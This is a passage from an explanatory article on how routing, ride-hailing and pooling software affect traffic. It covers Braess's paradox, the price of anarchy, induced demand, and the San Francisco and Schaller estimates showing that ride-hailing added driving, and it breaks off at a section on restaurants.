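# Side effects of AI-driven changes to urban transport on economies and social life

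## Why improving traffic has side effects: what was known before 2010

Since about 2010, companies and city governments have let software make a growing share of decisions about urban travel. Programs now match passengers with drivers, choose routes, time traffic lights, schedule school buses and, in some cities, drive taxis. Each program is designed for a narrow goal, such as a shorter trip or a cheaper bus fleet, and people respond by travelling more, moving house, changing jobs or complaining to the council. Traffic engineers and economists had studied such responses for decades before the software arrived, mostly by observing what drivers did when governments built roads.

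A navigation app might save a driver four minutes by sending them off a jammed main road and down a side street. If several hundred other drivers get the same advice, the side street fills, and its residents ask the council for barriers. Once the barriers are in place, the shops behind them lose the customers who used to drive past. This example is invented, and its last step is only an illustration, but the earlier steps are familiar. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (Bellenguez, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) describes through traffic filling residential streets, councils restricting access, and the traffic moving on to neighbouring areas.

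The app is an *optimising system*, meaning software that chooses actions to raise or lower a measured quantity, here one driver's travel time. The noise on the side street is a *side effect*, a result of the system's actions that is not included in its objective. The barriers and the lost customers are *second-order effects*, which arise because people, firms or governments respond to the first change. Little of this requires machine learning. The core of a navigation app is ordinary optimisation, a search for the shortest path through a network, for which Edsger Dijkstra published the classic method in 1959. Companies add machine learning mainly to forecast how long each stretch of road will take.

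### Merton's five causes

Side effects can be foreseen. The app's designers may know that side streets will get noisier and still leave noise out of the objective. But many side effects are unforeseen, and the sociologist Robert Merton gave five causes for this in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). He also warned against assuming that an unforeseen result must be bad.

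Ignorance is the plainest cause of side effects. People act without the knowledge they need, sometimes because nobody has it. Wardrop, doing research for Britain's Road Research Board, worked out in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952) how drivers should spread themselves over alternative routes, but he noted that nobody had yet studied a road network closely enough to use the method in practice. Another cause is error, or bad reasoning, which often comes from assuming that something will keep working as it did before. Wardrop describes planners who picked a speed for a new road and then assigned every vehicle to the quickest route, although the traffic they had just moved would change the speeds.

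People sometimes want an immediate result so much that they do not consider what else will follow. Merton called this the "imperious immediacy of interest". Wardrop describes two traffic schemes that would both look successful to an engineer who cared only about speed, although one of them made journeys take longer. After the town of Slough, west of London, introduced a one-way system, average speed rose by 10 per cent, from 13.8 to 15.2 miles per hour. But drivers had to take longer routes, which raised the average distance by 21 per cent and the average journey time by about 10 per cent. A similar scheme on Holland Road in London cut journey times by 10 per cent.

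Merton also described people who act on a basic value without weighing the consequences, and who may undermine that value by doing so. His example was the Protestant ethic, in which hard work and thrift create wealth that eventually puts an end to thrift. In transport, if a city's leaders refuse to charge for roads at rush hour because they believe public roads should be free and open to everyone, residents will get stuck in traffic and be unable to move freely.

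A self-defeating prediction is one that turns out wrong because people act on it. For example, if a radio bulletin warns of a long jam on the ring road and listeners stay away, the ring road clears and the alternatives fill up. A navigation app's advice also depends on predicted travel times, so it can go wrong in the same way if enough drivers follow it.

### User equilibrium and system optimum

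Merton's causes are loose categories, but route choice has an exact theory, which starts with Wardrop. He considered a fixed flow of vehicles between two places, with several routes that each get slower as more vehicles use them, and described two patterns the traffic might form. In the *user equilibrium*, as later writers named it, every route in use takes the same time and a single vehicle on any unused route would take longer, so no driver can save time by changing route alone. In the *system optimum*, "the average journey time is a minimum", so all the drivers together spend the fewest possible hours on the road. Wardrop thought the equilibrium quite likely in practice, since drivers would keep switching routes until they had nothing left to gain, but no comparable process leads them to the optimum.

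The difference comes down to one term. If *q* vehicles use a route and each takes time *t*(*q*), the route uses up *q* × *t*(*q*) of driving time in total. One more vehicle adds

*t*(*q*) + *q* × *t*′(*q*),

where *t*′(*q*) is the extra time each vehicle loses when another joins. Drivers compare routes by *t*(*q*), their own travel time. For the total to be at its minimum, the whole sum has to be equal on all the routes in use, including the delay that a driver causes to everybody else. The economist Anthony Downs (2004), in *Still Stuck in Traffic*, made the same point about prices: commuters who join a crowded expressway at rush hour do not pay for the congestion they add.

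Wardrop did not expect a large gap between the equilibrium and the optimal traffic pattern. In a made-up case with three routes, the optimal pattern was only slightly better. Wardrop also knew that drivers care about comfort and road conditions, not just time. The equilibrium also depends on drivers knowing how long each route takes, which they did not for most of the twentieth century. Alexis Madrigal wrote in Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* that most people stuck to freeways and main roads before phones had maps. Navigation apps supply the missing information, so they should bring real traffic closer to the user equilibrium, along with any inefficiency that involves.

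### Braess's paradox

The inefficiency can be bad enough that a new road slows everyone down. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess proved this in 1968; the English version is Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger's *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (2005).

In the version now common in textbooks, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either town A or town B. A narrow road from Start to A takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of drivers on it. A wide road from A to End takes 45 minutes however many people use it. The route through B has the same kinds of road in the opposite order, with a wide 45-minute road from Start to B and a narrow T/100-minute road from B to End.

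If *a* drivers go through A and *b* go through B, their times are *a*/100 + 45 and *b*/100 + 45. These are equal only when *a* = *b* = 2,000. Everyone then takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes, and nobody has a reason to switch.

Now the government opens a link from A to B so short that driving it takes no time. The first driver to try Start–A–B–End spends 20 minutes on one narrow road and 20.01 on the other, and saves almost 25 minutes. Other drivers copy this, because a narrow road takes only 40 minutes even with all 4,000 cars on it, while a wide one always takes 45. Every driver ends up using both narrow roads, and the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who goes back to an old route alone takes 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, as HEGL's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, from a mathematics laboratory at Heidelberg University, also shows.

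All 4,000 drivers would save 15 minutes if they agreed to ignore the link, but then each could save even more by breaking the agreement. A dispatcher who could assign routes would do best by sending 500 drivers across the link and 1,750 along each of the old routes, which is slightly better than closing the link.

| Route | No link | Link open, drivers choose | Link open, dispatcher chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
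| Start–A–End | 2,000 drivers, 65 min | 0 drivers (85 min for anyone who tries) | 1,750 drivers, 67.5 min |
| Start–B–End | 2,000 drivers, 65 min | 0 drivers (85 min for anyone who tries) | 1,750 drivers, 67.5 min |
| Start–A–B–End | not available | 4,000 drivers, 80 min | 500 drivers, 45 min |
| Average | 65 min | 80 min | about 64.7 min |

The dispatcher's plan would not last a day if people could choose their own routes, because 3,500 of them would have a route available that was 22.5 minutes faster than their own.

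Braess remarks in a short note, *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, that this is "not a real paradox", only a situation in which one has to distinguish an equilibrium from an optimum. It is harder to say how often it happens on real streets. People often cite two examples. Congestion around 42nd Street in Manhattan eased when New York closed the street for Earth Day in 1990, and traffic in Seoul sped up after the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway. But closing a road also discourages some people from driving, which would reduce traffic even without the paradox, and one day on one street is limited evidence.

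### The price of anarchy

Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced a general measure of this kind of loss in 1999, now called the *price of anarchy*. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues, 2016) defines it for roads as total travel time when drivers choose their own routes, divided by total travel time under the best possible routing. A value of 1 means that letting drivers choose adds no travel time. In the example above, the price of anarchy is 1 before the link opens and 80/64.69, or about 1.24, afterwards.

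If the travel time on every road is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the traffic, the price of anarchy cannot exceed 4/3, however complicated the network. A two-road example like those the economist Arthur Pigou discussed in 1920 reaches this limit exactly. A thousand drivers can take a wide road, which always takes 60 minutes, or a narrow one, which takes 60 minutes if all of them use it and proportionally less if fewer do. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it, and the average trip is 60 minutes. If half the drivers took each road, 500 would have a 30-minute trip and 500 a 60-minute trip, for an average of 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 60/45, or 4/3.

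To prove the bound, suppose a road carries *x* cars at the user equilibrium and takes *ax* + *b* minutes, and would carry *y* cars at the system optimum. If travel times were fixed at their equilibrium values, every driver would already be on a fastest route, so moving drivers to the optimal routes could not reduce the total. The equilibrium total *E*, which is the sum of *x*(*ax* + *b*) over all roads, is therefore no larger than the sum of *y*(*ax* + *b*). The optimal total *O* is the sum of *y*(*ay* + *b*), which is smaller than the sum of *y*(*ax* + *b*) by the sum of *ay*(*x* − *y*). Because *y*(*x* − *y*) is never more than *x*²/4, that difference is at most a quarter of *E*. Hence *E* ≤ *O* + *E*/4, and *E* ≤ (4/3)*O*.

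On real roads, the first few cars cause little delay, but delays grow quickly as the road nears capacity. For the fourth-power curve that traffic engineers commonly use to model this, the ceiling is about 2.15.

These are worst cases, and typical ones are milder. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) calculates the price of anarchy for the road network of Sioux Falls, a standard test case. It is exactly 1 up to roughly 37,000 trips an hour, rises above 1 in moderate traffic and falls back towards 1 when traffic is very heavy. But the paper also constructs a network of three roads where selfish routing is inefficient at every level of traffic. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017) compares the recorded trips of students in Singapore with the best available times, and finds a ratio of between 1.40 and 1.94 for those who used private transport. This range is rough because the best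 times came from Google's route planner, not from a calculated system optimum.

### Induced demand

All of this assumes a fixed number of drivers. In a real city, a faster road attracts more of them. The extra travel caused by travel becoming faster, cheaper or easier is called *induced demand*. The general idea is older than cars. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

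In *The Law of Peak-Hour Expressway Congestion* (1962), Downs stated that peak-hour congestion on urban commuter expressways rises to meet maximum capacity. Downs later called the process behind this triple convergence. When a city widens an expressway, traffic on it speeds up at first. Then drivers switch to it from other roads, drivers who had been travelling earlier or later move back to the peak, and some bus and train passengers start to drive. The rush-hour jam returns, though it may not last as long as before.

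Triple convergence explains why the jam returns. It does not establish that the city as a whole drives much more, because a driver who changes road or hour may cover the same distance as before. To find that out, somebody had to measure driving across whole cities. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, a study they had first circulated in 2009, did so for 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. They used federal records of the length, lanes and daily traffic of interstate highways, and they wanted an *elasticity*: the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one per cent. Here the quantities were total distance driven on a city's interstates and the lane-kilometres of interstate it had. (Total distance driven by all vehicles, with or without passengers, usually appears in American work as *vehicle miles travelled*, or VMT.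 Duranton and Turner count in kilometres, which makes no difference to an elasticity.)

Duranton and Turner compared cities that have many lanes with cities that have few, controlling for population and geography, and got an elasticity of 0.86. This comparison is misleading if governments build roads where traffic is already growing or to support places in decline, as they may do. So Duranton and Turner also looked at changes within each city from one decade to the next, which removes the effect of the city's permanent features, and got 1.00.

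Their preferred method uses instruments, which are facts that help explain where the roads are but should have no other connection with how much people drive today. They found three: the government's 1947 plan for the interstate network, the railway lines of 1898, and the routes of exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850. Highways often follow the same lines as the expeditions, but explorers looking for an easy way across the plains could hardly have anticipated traffic in 2003. This method gives an elasticity of 1.03, with a margin of error of about 0.2. The best reason to believe the result is that the three methods have different weaknesses and nearly agree. An elasticity of 1 means that 10 per cent more interstate brings 10 per cent more driving on it, so each lane ends up as busy as before.

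New lanes account for only a small part of the growth in driving over the twenty years, because lane-kilometres in the average city rose by about 12 per cent while driving on them more than doubled. Duranton and Turner's finding is much better supported for interstates than for ordinary main roads. For main roads, they report elasticities between 0.67 and 0.89, but these come only from simple comparisons between cities, because their historical instruments do not predict where those roads were built. Earlier researchers, who studied California counties or whole states, had mostly found elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7.

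Duranton and Turner then attribute 19 to 29 per cent of the extra driving to trucks and other commercial traffic, 9 to 39 per cent to residents who drive more, 5 to 21 per cent to people who move to the city, and at most 10 per cent to traffic from other roads. The upper figures add up to nearly the whole increase and the lower ones to only a third, so the breakdown is much less certain than the total. They also found no sign that more buses reduce driving, since other drivers can use the space if a bus takes some off the road.

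That last result matters for any system meant to clear the streets by carrying people more efficiently. Duranton and Turner measured lanes, which software does not add, but both lanes and software can reduce the time and trouble a trip takes. In Duranton and Turner's model, people add trips until the last one is just worth the time and trouble, so a new lane leads to more driving because it makes trips easier. Better-timed traffic lights can do the same, and so can an app that makes jams predictable. Bellenguez and colleagues point out that when people can predict jams, they may make trips they would otherwise have avoided. The direction of the effect therefore carries over from roads to software, but the figure of 1 does not, because nobody knows how many lane-kilometres an app is equivalent to.

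Induced demand and Braess's paradox both involve a new road that fails to help, but *Braess's Paradox Implies Reduced Demand* (Levinson, 2026) shows that they change the number of trips in opposite directions. In Braess's original example, the new link raises everyone's travel time from 83 to 92. If people can choose to stay at home, some will do so when a new road makes travel slower. Levinson let the number of trips vary under 143 different assumptions about demand. The link made travel slower in 97 cases, and the number of trips fell in all of them. In the other 46, the number of trips rose, which is ordinary induced demand.

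### What an extra trip is worth

Somebody who takes a better job because the drive has become bearable benefits from induced travel, as does a shop that can deliver to more customers, though critics of road building often treat such travel as a waste. Downs, in Access Magazine, even defended congestion as the balancing mechanism that lets Americans pursue goals they value, such as working at the same hours as other people and living in low-density places.

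Suppose an improvement cuts a trip from 30 minutes to 26, after allowing for any new traffic, and daily trips rise from 10,000 to 11,000. The people who made the original 10,000 trips save 40,000 minutes. Those who make the 1,000 new trips were unwilling to spend 30 minutes on them but are willing to spend 26, so each new trip brings a gain equivalent to between zero and four minutes. If the average is two, the new trips add 2,000 minutes, for a total benefit of 42,000 minutes a day. Total travel time falls from 300,000 minutes to 286,000, so an official who looked only at that total would put the benefit at 14,000 minutes, a third of its actual size.

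How much this helps justify a real project depends on how much of the time saving lasts. In their 2009 working paper, Duranton and Turner estimated that a city's demand for driving is "very elastic", meaning that a slight fall in the cost of driving leads people to drive much more. If so, traffic grows until the trip takes nearly as long as before. The original drivers then save almost no time, and the new trips are worth barely more than they cost the people who make them. Meanwhile, the extra cars bring noise, crashes and exhaust to people who made no trip. Induced travel benefits the traveller, often only slightly, and the burden on others may be larger, but a rise in VMT does not by itself prove that a project did harm.

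### Measuring an effect after the fact

To say that a system caused anything, a researcher needs a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened without it. Planners can produce one in advance with demand models, but afterwards it has to come from observation. Traffic engineers of Wardrop's day mostly compared conditions before and after a change. Wardrop calculated that an engineer needs about 160 timed runs before the change and 160 after it to reliably detect a 10 per cent difference in journey time. That many runs reduce the risk of a chance result, but a new factory or a rise in the price of petrol in the months between could still distort the comparison.

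*Difference-in-differences* deals with part of this problem by comparing the affected places with places that the system did not affect. Suppose an app begins to recommend a certain street, and daily traffic there rises from 1,000 cars to 1,400. Over the same months, traffic on similar streets that the app does not recommend rises from 900 to 1,100. Traffic was evidently growing anyway, so the effect is the 400 extra cars on the recommended street minus the 200 extra on the comparison streets, or 200 cars a day.

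The subtraction is valid only if traffic on all the streets would have grown by the same amount without the app. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether traffic in the two groups grew by similar amounts beforehand. Duranton and Turner's comparison of changes within cities closely resembles this method, and they ran a similar check. They tested whether the roads a city built between 1993 and 2003 were associated with its traffic growth in the decade before. They should not have been, but there was a small association. It may mean that governments build some roads in response to traffic, or only that cities that build in one decade tend to build in the next.

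Transport studies face an added difficulty because streets connect. Suppose 100 of the cars on the recommended street came from the comparison streets. Without the app, traffic would have reached 1,200 cars a day on the comparison streets and 1,300 on the recommended one. The app's true effect on the recommended street is therefore 100 cars a day, but the calculation gives 200. Researchers can avoid this error by choosing comparison streets too far away for cars to have moved between the two, usually in a different city, but then they have to argue that the two cities were alike.

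## Ride-hailing and the forecast of fewer cars, 2010 to 2023

*Ride-hailing* means car trips with a human driver that passengers book and pay for through an app such as Uber or Lyft. (American regulators call the firms transportation network companies, or TNCs.) When a passenger requests a car, the software assigns a driver and sets a fare. Passengers can also agree to share the car for a lower fare, which is called pooling. The software then searches for another passenger going the same way.

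Researchers usually treat the choice of driver as a matching problem, in which the goal is to pair waiting passengers with free cars using the fewest miles of driving or at the lowest cost. Many of the published methods, including the two described below, use ordinary optimisation, while others use machine learning. *A Ridesharing Choice Behavioral Equilibrium Model* reviews this research and notes that most of it takes travel times as given and leaves out congestion. The delay that ride-hailing cars cause to other traffic is therefore a side effect that most of these methods don't take into account.

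Ride-hailing fares rise when requests outnumber free cars, which attracts drivers and puts off some passengers. In *Demand and Consumer Surplus in the On-demand Economy*, Lam and Liu (2017) used fares and waiting times from New York to estimate how much passengers gain from ride-hailing. They put the gain at 72 cents for every dollar spent and attributed 64 per cent of it to the changing fares. Passengers gained most at the times and places that taxis and public transport served badly.

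Ride-hailing was also supposed to reduce traffic. Two strangers who would each have driven could share one car. Commuters could take a short ride to a station and continue by train. People who could always get a ride might sell their cars and walk or take the bus more often. Erhardt, Roy and colleagues (2019) list these arguments in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* and note that the companies said they envisioned a future with less congestion. Uber promised to take "1 million cars off the road in New York City", according to a 2017 newspaper article listed by Schaller Consulting, the firm of Bruce Schaller, a former deputy commissioner in the city's transportation department.

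### The MIT forecasts

The architect Carlo Ratti directs the Senseable City Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which uses large data sets to study cities. In the lab's study *Quantifying the benefits of vehicle pooling with shareability networks*, Santi, Resta and colleagues (2013) estimated how many of New York's taxi trips could have been shared without delaying anyone by more than a few minutes. They had the time and place of every pickup and drop-off by the city's 13,586 taxis in 2011, and analyzed the about 150 million trips within Manhattan.

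Santi and colleagues turned the trips into a network, with a point for each trip. A line joins two points if one taxi could carry both passengers at once for at least part of the way and deliver each of them within a set delay. The computer then chooses lines so that no trip belongs to more than one pair. Suppose trip P could be combined with Q, Q with R, and R with S, saving 3, 12 and 4 minutes of driving respectively. Pairing P with Q and R with S puts all four passengers in shared cars but saves only 7 minutes, while pairing Q with R saves 12 minutes but leaves P and S to travel alone. Santi and colleagues calculated one solution that shared as many trips as possible and another that saved as much driving time as possible.

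Santi and colleagues calculated that pairing taxi trips would save 40 per cent of driving time if the computer knew every trip of the year in advance and passengers accepted a delay of up to five minutes. A real dispatcher does not know future trips, and when the computer could combine only trips that started within a minute of each other, the saving fell to 32 per cent. Both figures exclude the time taxis spend empty. Taxis carried passengers for about 75 per cent of their time on duty, so the savings were roughly 30 and 24 per cent of all taxi driving. Combining three trips instead of two brought only a modest improvement, and finding the best combinations of four or more took too much computation to be practical.

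Alonso-Mora, Samaranayake and colleagues (2017), in *On-demand high-capacity ride-sharing via dynamic trip-vehicle assignment*, removed much of that limit. Most of them worked at a different MIT laboratory, the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Their program can put up to ten passengers in a vehicle and change its route as new requests arrive. It first works out which vehicles could serve which requests, then which groups of requests could share a vehicle. It then uses integer linear programming, in which each possible assignment is either used or not, to look for the best set that does not send two cars to the same passenger. It starts with a quick, rough assignment and improves it as much as it can in the time available. It also sends idle cars towards areas where more requests are likely.

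They tested the program on about 3 million New York taxi rides. In the simulation, 3,000 four-passenger cars served 98 per cent of the rides that had occupied more than 13,000 taxis, with an average wait of under three minutes.

The university's publicity turned this into a claim about traffic. MIT News' *How ride-sharing can improve traffic, save money, and help the environment* said that pooling could cut the number of "vehicles on the road" by a factor of three. *Study*, MIT CSAIL's version of the same release, said "taxis" instead, which is what the researchers had simulated. Even for taxis, fleet size is a poor guide to traffic, because a fleet with a quarter as many cars drives more than a quarter as many miles if each car is busy all day.

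### The same trips in fewer cars

Both forecasts began with a fixed list of real taxi trips. Pooling was meant to make such trips cheaper, but the calculations left out any subway passengers who would switch to cars and any new trips people would make because of the lower price. The economist Joe Cortright called this the "fixed demand fallacy" in City Observatory's *Pollyanna’s ride-sharing breakthrough*. He pointed out that Manhattan had about 360,000 taxi rides a day, while about 2.8 million people a day travelled to or from it by public transport.

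His two numbers show how little switching it would take to undo the saving. If pooling cuts the driving per ride by 24 per cent, total driving returns to its old level once the number of rides has grown by 0.24/0.76, or about 32 per cent. That is 114,000 extra rides a day, or 4 per cent of the public transport trips. With the 40 per cent headline saving, the break-even point is 240,000 rides, which is still less than 9 per cent of them. (This treats the new rides as similar to the old ones, and assumes that the new passengers would not otherwise have been in a car.)

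Santi and colleagues did not expect demand to stay fixed in practice. They wrote that the "ultimate goal" was a more attractive taxi service that would draw more passengers and use as many taxis as before, or even more. Taxi companies might well want that, but it would not reduce the number of taxis on the streets.

### San Francisco with and without ride-hailing

Ride-hailing cars made 15 per cent of all vehicle trips within San Francisco in 2016, twelve times as many as taxis. The companies would not provide the records Erhardt and colleagues needed to measure the effect on traffic, so the researchers used data scraped from the two largest companies' systems. For six weeks in late 2016, a program had logged the positions of available cars every five seconds. A car disappeared from the log when its driver accepted a ride and reappeared after the passenger got out, so each gap indicated a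 trip and roughly where it began and ended.

Erhardt and colleagues also needed a counterfactual, because San Francisco's traffic would have slowed somewhat even without ride-hailing. Between 2010 and 2016, the city's population grew from 805,000 to 876,000 and the number of jobs from 545,000 to 703,000. The county's travel model simulates the daily journeys of about 7.5 million people in the Bay Area. Its operators had fitted it to 2010 conditions, and it did not include ride-hailing. The researchers entered the actual population, jobs and street layout of 2016 to estimate what that year's traffic would have been without the apps.

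The final step was to compare these estimates with recorded speeds on about 1,450 stretches of road at five times of day. Traffic had slowed by more than growth in jobs and population could explain, especially on the streets and at the hours with the most ride-hailing. Each additional ride-hailing car on a street was associated with a net increase of 0.69 cars, so it displaced only about 0.31 of another car. If passengers had just left their own cars at home, the net increase would have been zero. Pickups and drop-offs slowed traffic further. On major roads, each one disrupted the kerb lane for an average of 145 seconds, although getting in or out takes about a minute, because the queue behind needs time to clear.

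| Average weekday | 2010 | 2016 without ride-hailing | 2016 with ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles travelled | 4.92 million | 5.28 million (+7%) | 5.56 million (+13%) |
| Hours of driving | 205,000 | 231,000 (+12%) | 266,000 (+30%) |
| Hours of delay | 65,000 | 79,000 (+22%) | 105,000 (+62%) |
| Average speed (mph) | 24.0 | 22.9 (−4%) | 20.9 (−13%) |

Ride-hailing added about 5 per cent to the miles driven in 2016 but about a third to delay (the time lost compared with driving on a clear road), because many of the extra cars were on downtown streets that were already close to capacity. Evenings and nights accounted for 43 per cent of ride-hailing mileage, which partly supports the argument by the companies' defenders that most rides take place late in the evening, when the roads have room. But another 26 per cent fell in the morning and afternoon rush hours, when delay rose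 by about 50 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent in the counterfactual without ride-hailing.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, whose staff had worked on the study, published its own breakdown in 2018. It attributed 51 per cent of the increase in delay, 47 per cent of the increase in miles driven and 55 per cent of the fall in speed to ride-hailing. Ride-hailing accounted for up to 73 per cent of the increase in congestion in the financial district, but had little effect in the western and southern neighbourhoods. Changes to the streets, such as new bus lanes, contributed less than 5 per cent.

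The 51 per cent is lower than the figure in the later paper, where ride-hailing accounts for 26,000 of the 40,500 added hours of delay, or 64 per cent. One possible reason is that delay grows faster than traffic, so analysts attribute more of the delay to whichever source of traffic they add last. Ride-hailing's share of all delay in 2016 is about a quarter in both publications, but this is not independent confirmation because they report largely the same work.

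Uber and Lyft disputed the results. KQED reported in 2018 that Uber said the county had ignored a surge in tourism and deliveries. Erhardt and colleagues could answer the point about tourism. Visitor numbers rose by 22 per cent, but this would add at most 1 per cent to trips within the city, and many visitors walk or take public transport. They could not fully answer the point about deliveries because they had no data on commercial vehicles. Their best argument is that delivery vans could explain the result only if they had increased on the same streets and at the same hours as ride-hailing cars. The effect of ride-hailing was largest in the evening, when a boom in deliveries is unlikely.

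The net increase of 0.69 cars is also uncertain. Some of the cars that seem to have disappeared may only have moved to quieter streets, in which case ride-hailing added more traffic than estimated. The travel model also assumes that people with the same jobs, homes and transport options behaved in 2016 as they had in 2010. San Francisco is unusually dense and has good public transport, so the percentages may not apply to a spread-out city.

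In 2016, by contrast, Li and two co-authors compared American urban areas before and after Uber arrived and found that congestion fell. Erhardt and colleagues object that this method treats a city with a handful of Uber cars the same as a city with thousands, and averages the crowded centre together with the suburbs. Those are good reasons to prefer the San Francisco estimate for San Francisco, but they do not rule out a different effect elsewhere.

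Uber and Lyft later gave their mileage data for September 2018 to a consulting firm they had hired. Using these data, Balding, Whinery and colleagues (2019), in *Estimated TNC Share of VMT in Six US Metropolitan Regions*, calculated that the two companies accounted for 12.8 per cent of all driving in San Francisco County but only 2.7 per cent in the wider region. Northern News, a planners' newsletter, reported that the county's estimate for weekdays in late 2016 had been about 6.5 per cent. In the San Francisco region, about 40 per cent of the companies' miles were driven with no passenger on board, which is known as *deadheading*.

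Repeating the study with official records would be difficult. California requires the companies to file annual reports, but *TNCs 2020* (San Francisco County Transportation Authority, 2023) found that the Lyft reports the county obtained for 2020 contained only 36 per cent of the required data. Those reports also gave two totals for Lyft's completed trips in the state that differed by 49.7 million. Lyft told PBS NewsHour that sharing data with researchers was a security risk.

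### How much driving pooling saves

Pooled rides, the part of ride-hailing that MIT had studied, might still have reduced driving even if ordinary rides did not. Schaller (2018) calculated the effect for large American cities in *The New Automobility*. An average ride carried its passenger 5.2 miles. The driver covered another 3.0 miles between passengers, 2.1 while waiting for a request and 0.9 on the way to the pickup, for a total of 8.2 miles.

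Schaller then used passenger surveys to estimate how much driving each ride replaced. About 20 per cent of passengers said that without the app they would have used a private car, and 20 per cent a taxi. The other 60 per cent would have taken public transport, walked, cycled or stayed at home, which would have added no car to the road. The average ride therefore replaced only 2.93 miles of driving, including the miles that taxis cruise empty. Ride-hailing cars drove 8.2 miles per ride, or 2.8 miles for each mile removed. With 20 per cent of rides pooled, the typical level in 2017, the distance per ride falls to 7.62 miles and the ratio to 2.6.

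| Schaller's scenario | Ride-hailing miles per passenger trip | Miles of driving replaced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling, everyone switches from a private car | 8.20 | 5.20 | 1.6 |
| No pooling, actual mix of passengers | 8.20 | 2.93 | 2.8 |
| 20% of rides pooled | 7.62 | 2.93 | 2.6 |
| 50% pooled (a goal Lyft had announced) | 6.46 | 2.93 | 2.2 |
| 75% pooled, far less empty driving | 4.14 | 2.93 | 1.4 |
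| Suburbs, 90% switch from a private car | 10.61 | 6.30 | 1.7 |

The 2.6 ratio covers all ride-hailing, most of which was not pooled, though people often quote it as the effect of pooled rides alone. Pooling lowers the ratio in Schaller's calculation, but by too little to offset the passengers who come from buses and trains. The calculation may still overstate the benefit of pooling, because it assumes that pooled and solo passengers would otherwise have travelled in the same ways. Schaller Consulting's *Can Sharing a Ride Make for Less Traffic?* (2021) reports that motorists who switched to ride-hailing mostly chose to ride alone, while pooled rides mainly attracted people from public transport and other ways of travelling that add little traffic.

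The surveys are the weakest part of the calculation, because they rely on people knowing what they would otherwise have done, and their results vary widely. In New York, 2 per cent of respondents said they would not have made the trip, against 22 per cent in a survey of seven metropolitan areas. The San Francisco study provides a check that doesn't depend on surveys. If each ride-hailing car displaces 0.31 of another car, it takes about 3.2 ride-hailing miles to remove one mile of other driving. The margin of error is wide, from about 2.2 to 5.8, but it includes the calculation's 2.6. Using data up to 2020, Schaller lowered most of his estimates. He estimated that ride-hailing, including pooled rides, increased the mileage of the trips concerned by 97 per cent in Chicago, 114 per cent in New York, 118 per cent in San Francisco and 157 per cent in Boston, or between 2.0 and 2.6 ride-hailing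 miles for each mile replaced.

Uber countered that its pooled rides had eliminated vehicle miles, according to The Drive's *Services Like UberPool and Lyft Line Are Making Traffic Worse, Report Says*. Both that claim and Schaller's result can be true, because a pooled ride saves miles when its two passengers would otherwise have taken separate Uber rides but adds miles when they would have taken a bus.

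### "We were wrong"

In September 2023, Ratti and John Rossant, the founder of a transport data organisation, published an opinion article in the San Francisco Chronicle, *Uber was supposed to help traffic. It didn't* (Ratti and Rossant, 2023). Its heading said that research at MIT had helped make the case for ride-sharing, and added, "We were wrong." Ratti's laboratory had worked with Uber on its pooled service after the early results. Slashdot's *Uber Was Supposed to Help Traffic. It Didn't* quotes their explanation that the research was "technically right" but had not allowed for changes in human behaviour. Cheaper car travel had drawn people away from walking, buses and subways. They also cite the 2.6 miles, but wrongly attribute them to Uber's pooled service alone. They withdrew the forecast but not the mathematics, which still gives the best way to pair a known set of trips.

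Critics had identified the mistake years earlier. Cortright published his objection in January 2017, the month the CSAIL paper appeared, and Streetsblog USA's *No, Giant Shared Ubers Aren’t About to Solve City Traffic Problems* reported that he accepted the maths but not the assumptions. Schaller's figures from New York followed a month later. SSTI (2017), an American transport policy group, reported his finding that public transport had absorbed the growth in the city's travel until about 2014, when ride-hailing began to take its passengers and add miles of driving. Sperling and Brown (2018) wrote in *How Lyft and Uber Can Fix—Not Cause—Congestion* that the shift was "to be expected", since the apps offer many of the advantages of public transport with more comfort, but they still thought pooling could help.

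In 2018 Ratti's laboratory calculated that New York could serve its taxi trips with 30 per cent fewer taxis if an algorithm assigned them. In an interview for Dezeen's *Algorithms could reduce taxi numbers by half, says Carlo Ratti*, he warned that driverless taxis might become so cheap that people would abandon public transport, causing "surreal gridlock". By then he no longer assumed that demand was fixed, but he maintained that better-managed fleets could reduce congestion "even in presence of a predicted increase in travel demand".

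The direction of the effect was foreseeable at the time. Duranton and Turner had measured induced demand on American highways before the first MIT forecast, and Santi and colleagues themselves hoped for more passengers. Of Merton's five causes, error fits better than ignorance, since the forecasts assumed that people would go on travelling as before. The size of the effect was much harder to predict, because it depended on how many passengers would come from buses and how many would agree to share, and records of past taxi rides contain neither number. Santi and colleagues left the willingness to share for future research. Lyft reported in 2015 that half its San Francisco trips were carpools, but by February 2018 strangers shared a car on only 22 per cent of Lyft's trips in New York and 23 per cent of Uber's.

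## What ride-hailing did to local businesses, housing, transit and road deaths

In 2014 the University of Chicago asked 43 leading economists whether consumers would gain if Uber and Lyft could compete with taxis on equal terms. All agreed, and none mentioned a cost to anyone else, as Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2020) point out in *The Cost of Convenience*. One such cost was slower traffic. Easier rides also changed where people ate, drank and lived, how often they took the bus or train, and possibly how many died on the roads.

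Most studies of these effects use difference-in-differences. UberX, the service in which drivers use their own cars, reached American cities at different times, so researchers compare cities that had it with cities that did not yet have it. However, good comparison cities soon run out. *VancUber* (Cairncross, Hall and Palsson, 2024) notes that Uber or Lyft entered 46 of the 50 largest metropolitan areas in the United States and Canada within 22 months. A study of effects in 2015 therefore has to compare New York and Los Angeles with places like Buffalo and Iowa City.

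### Restaurants and bars

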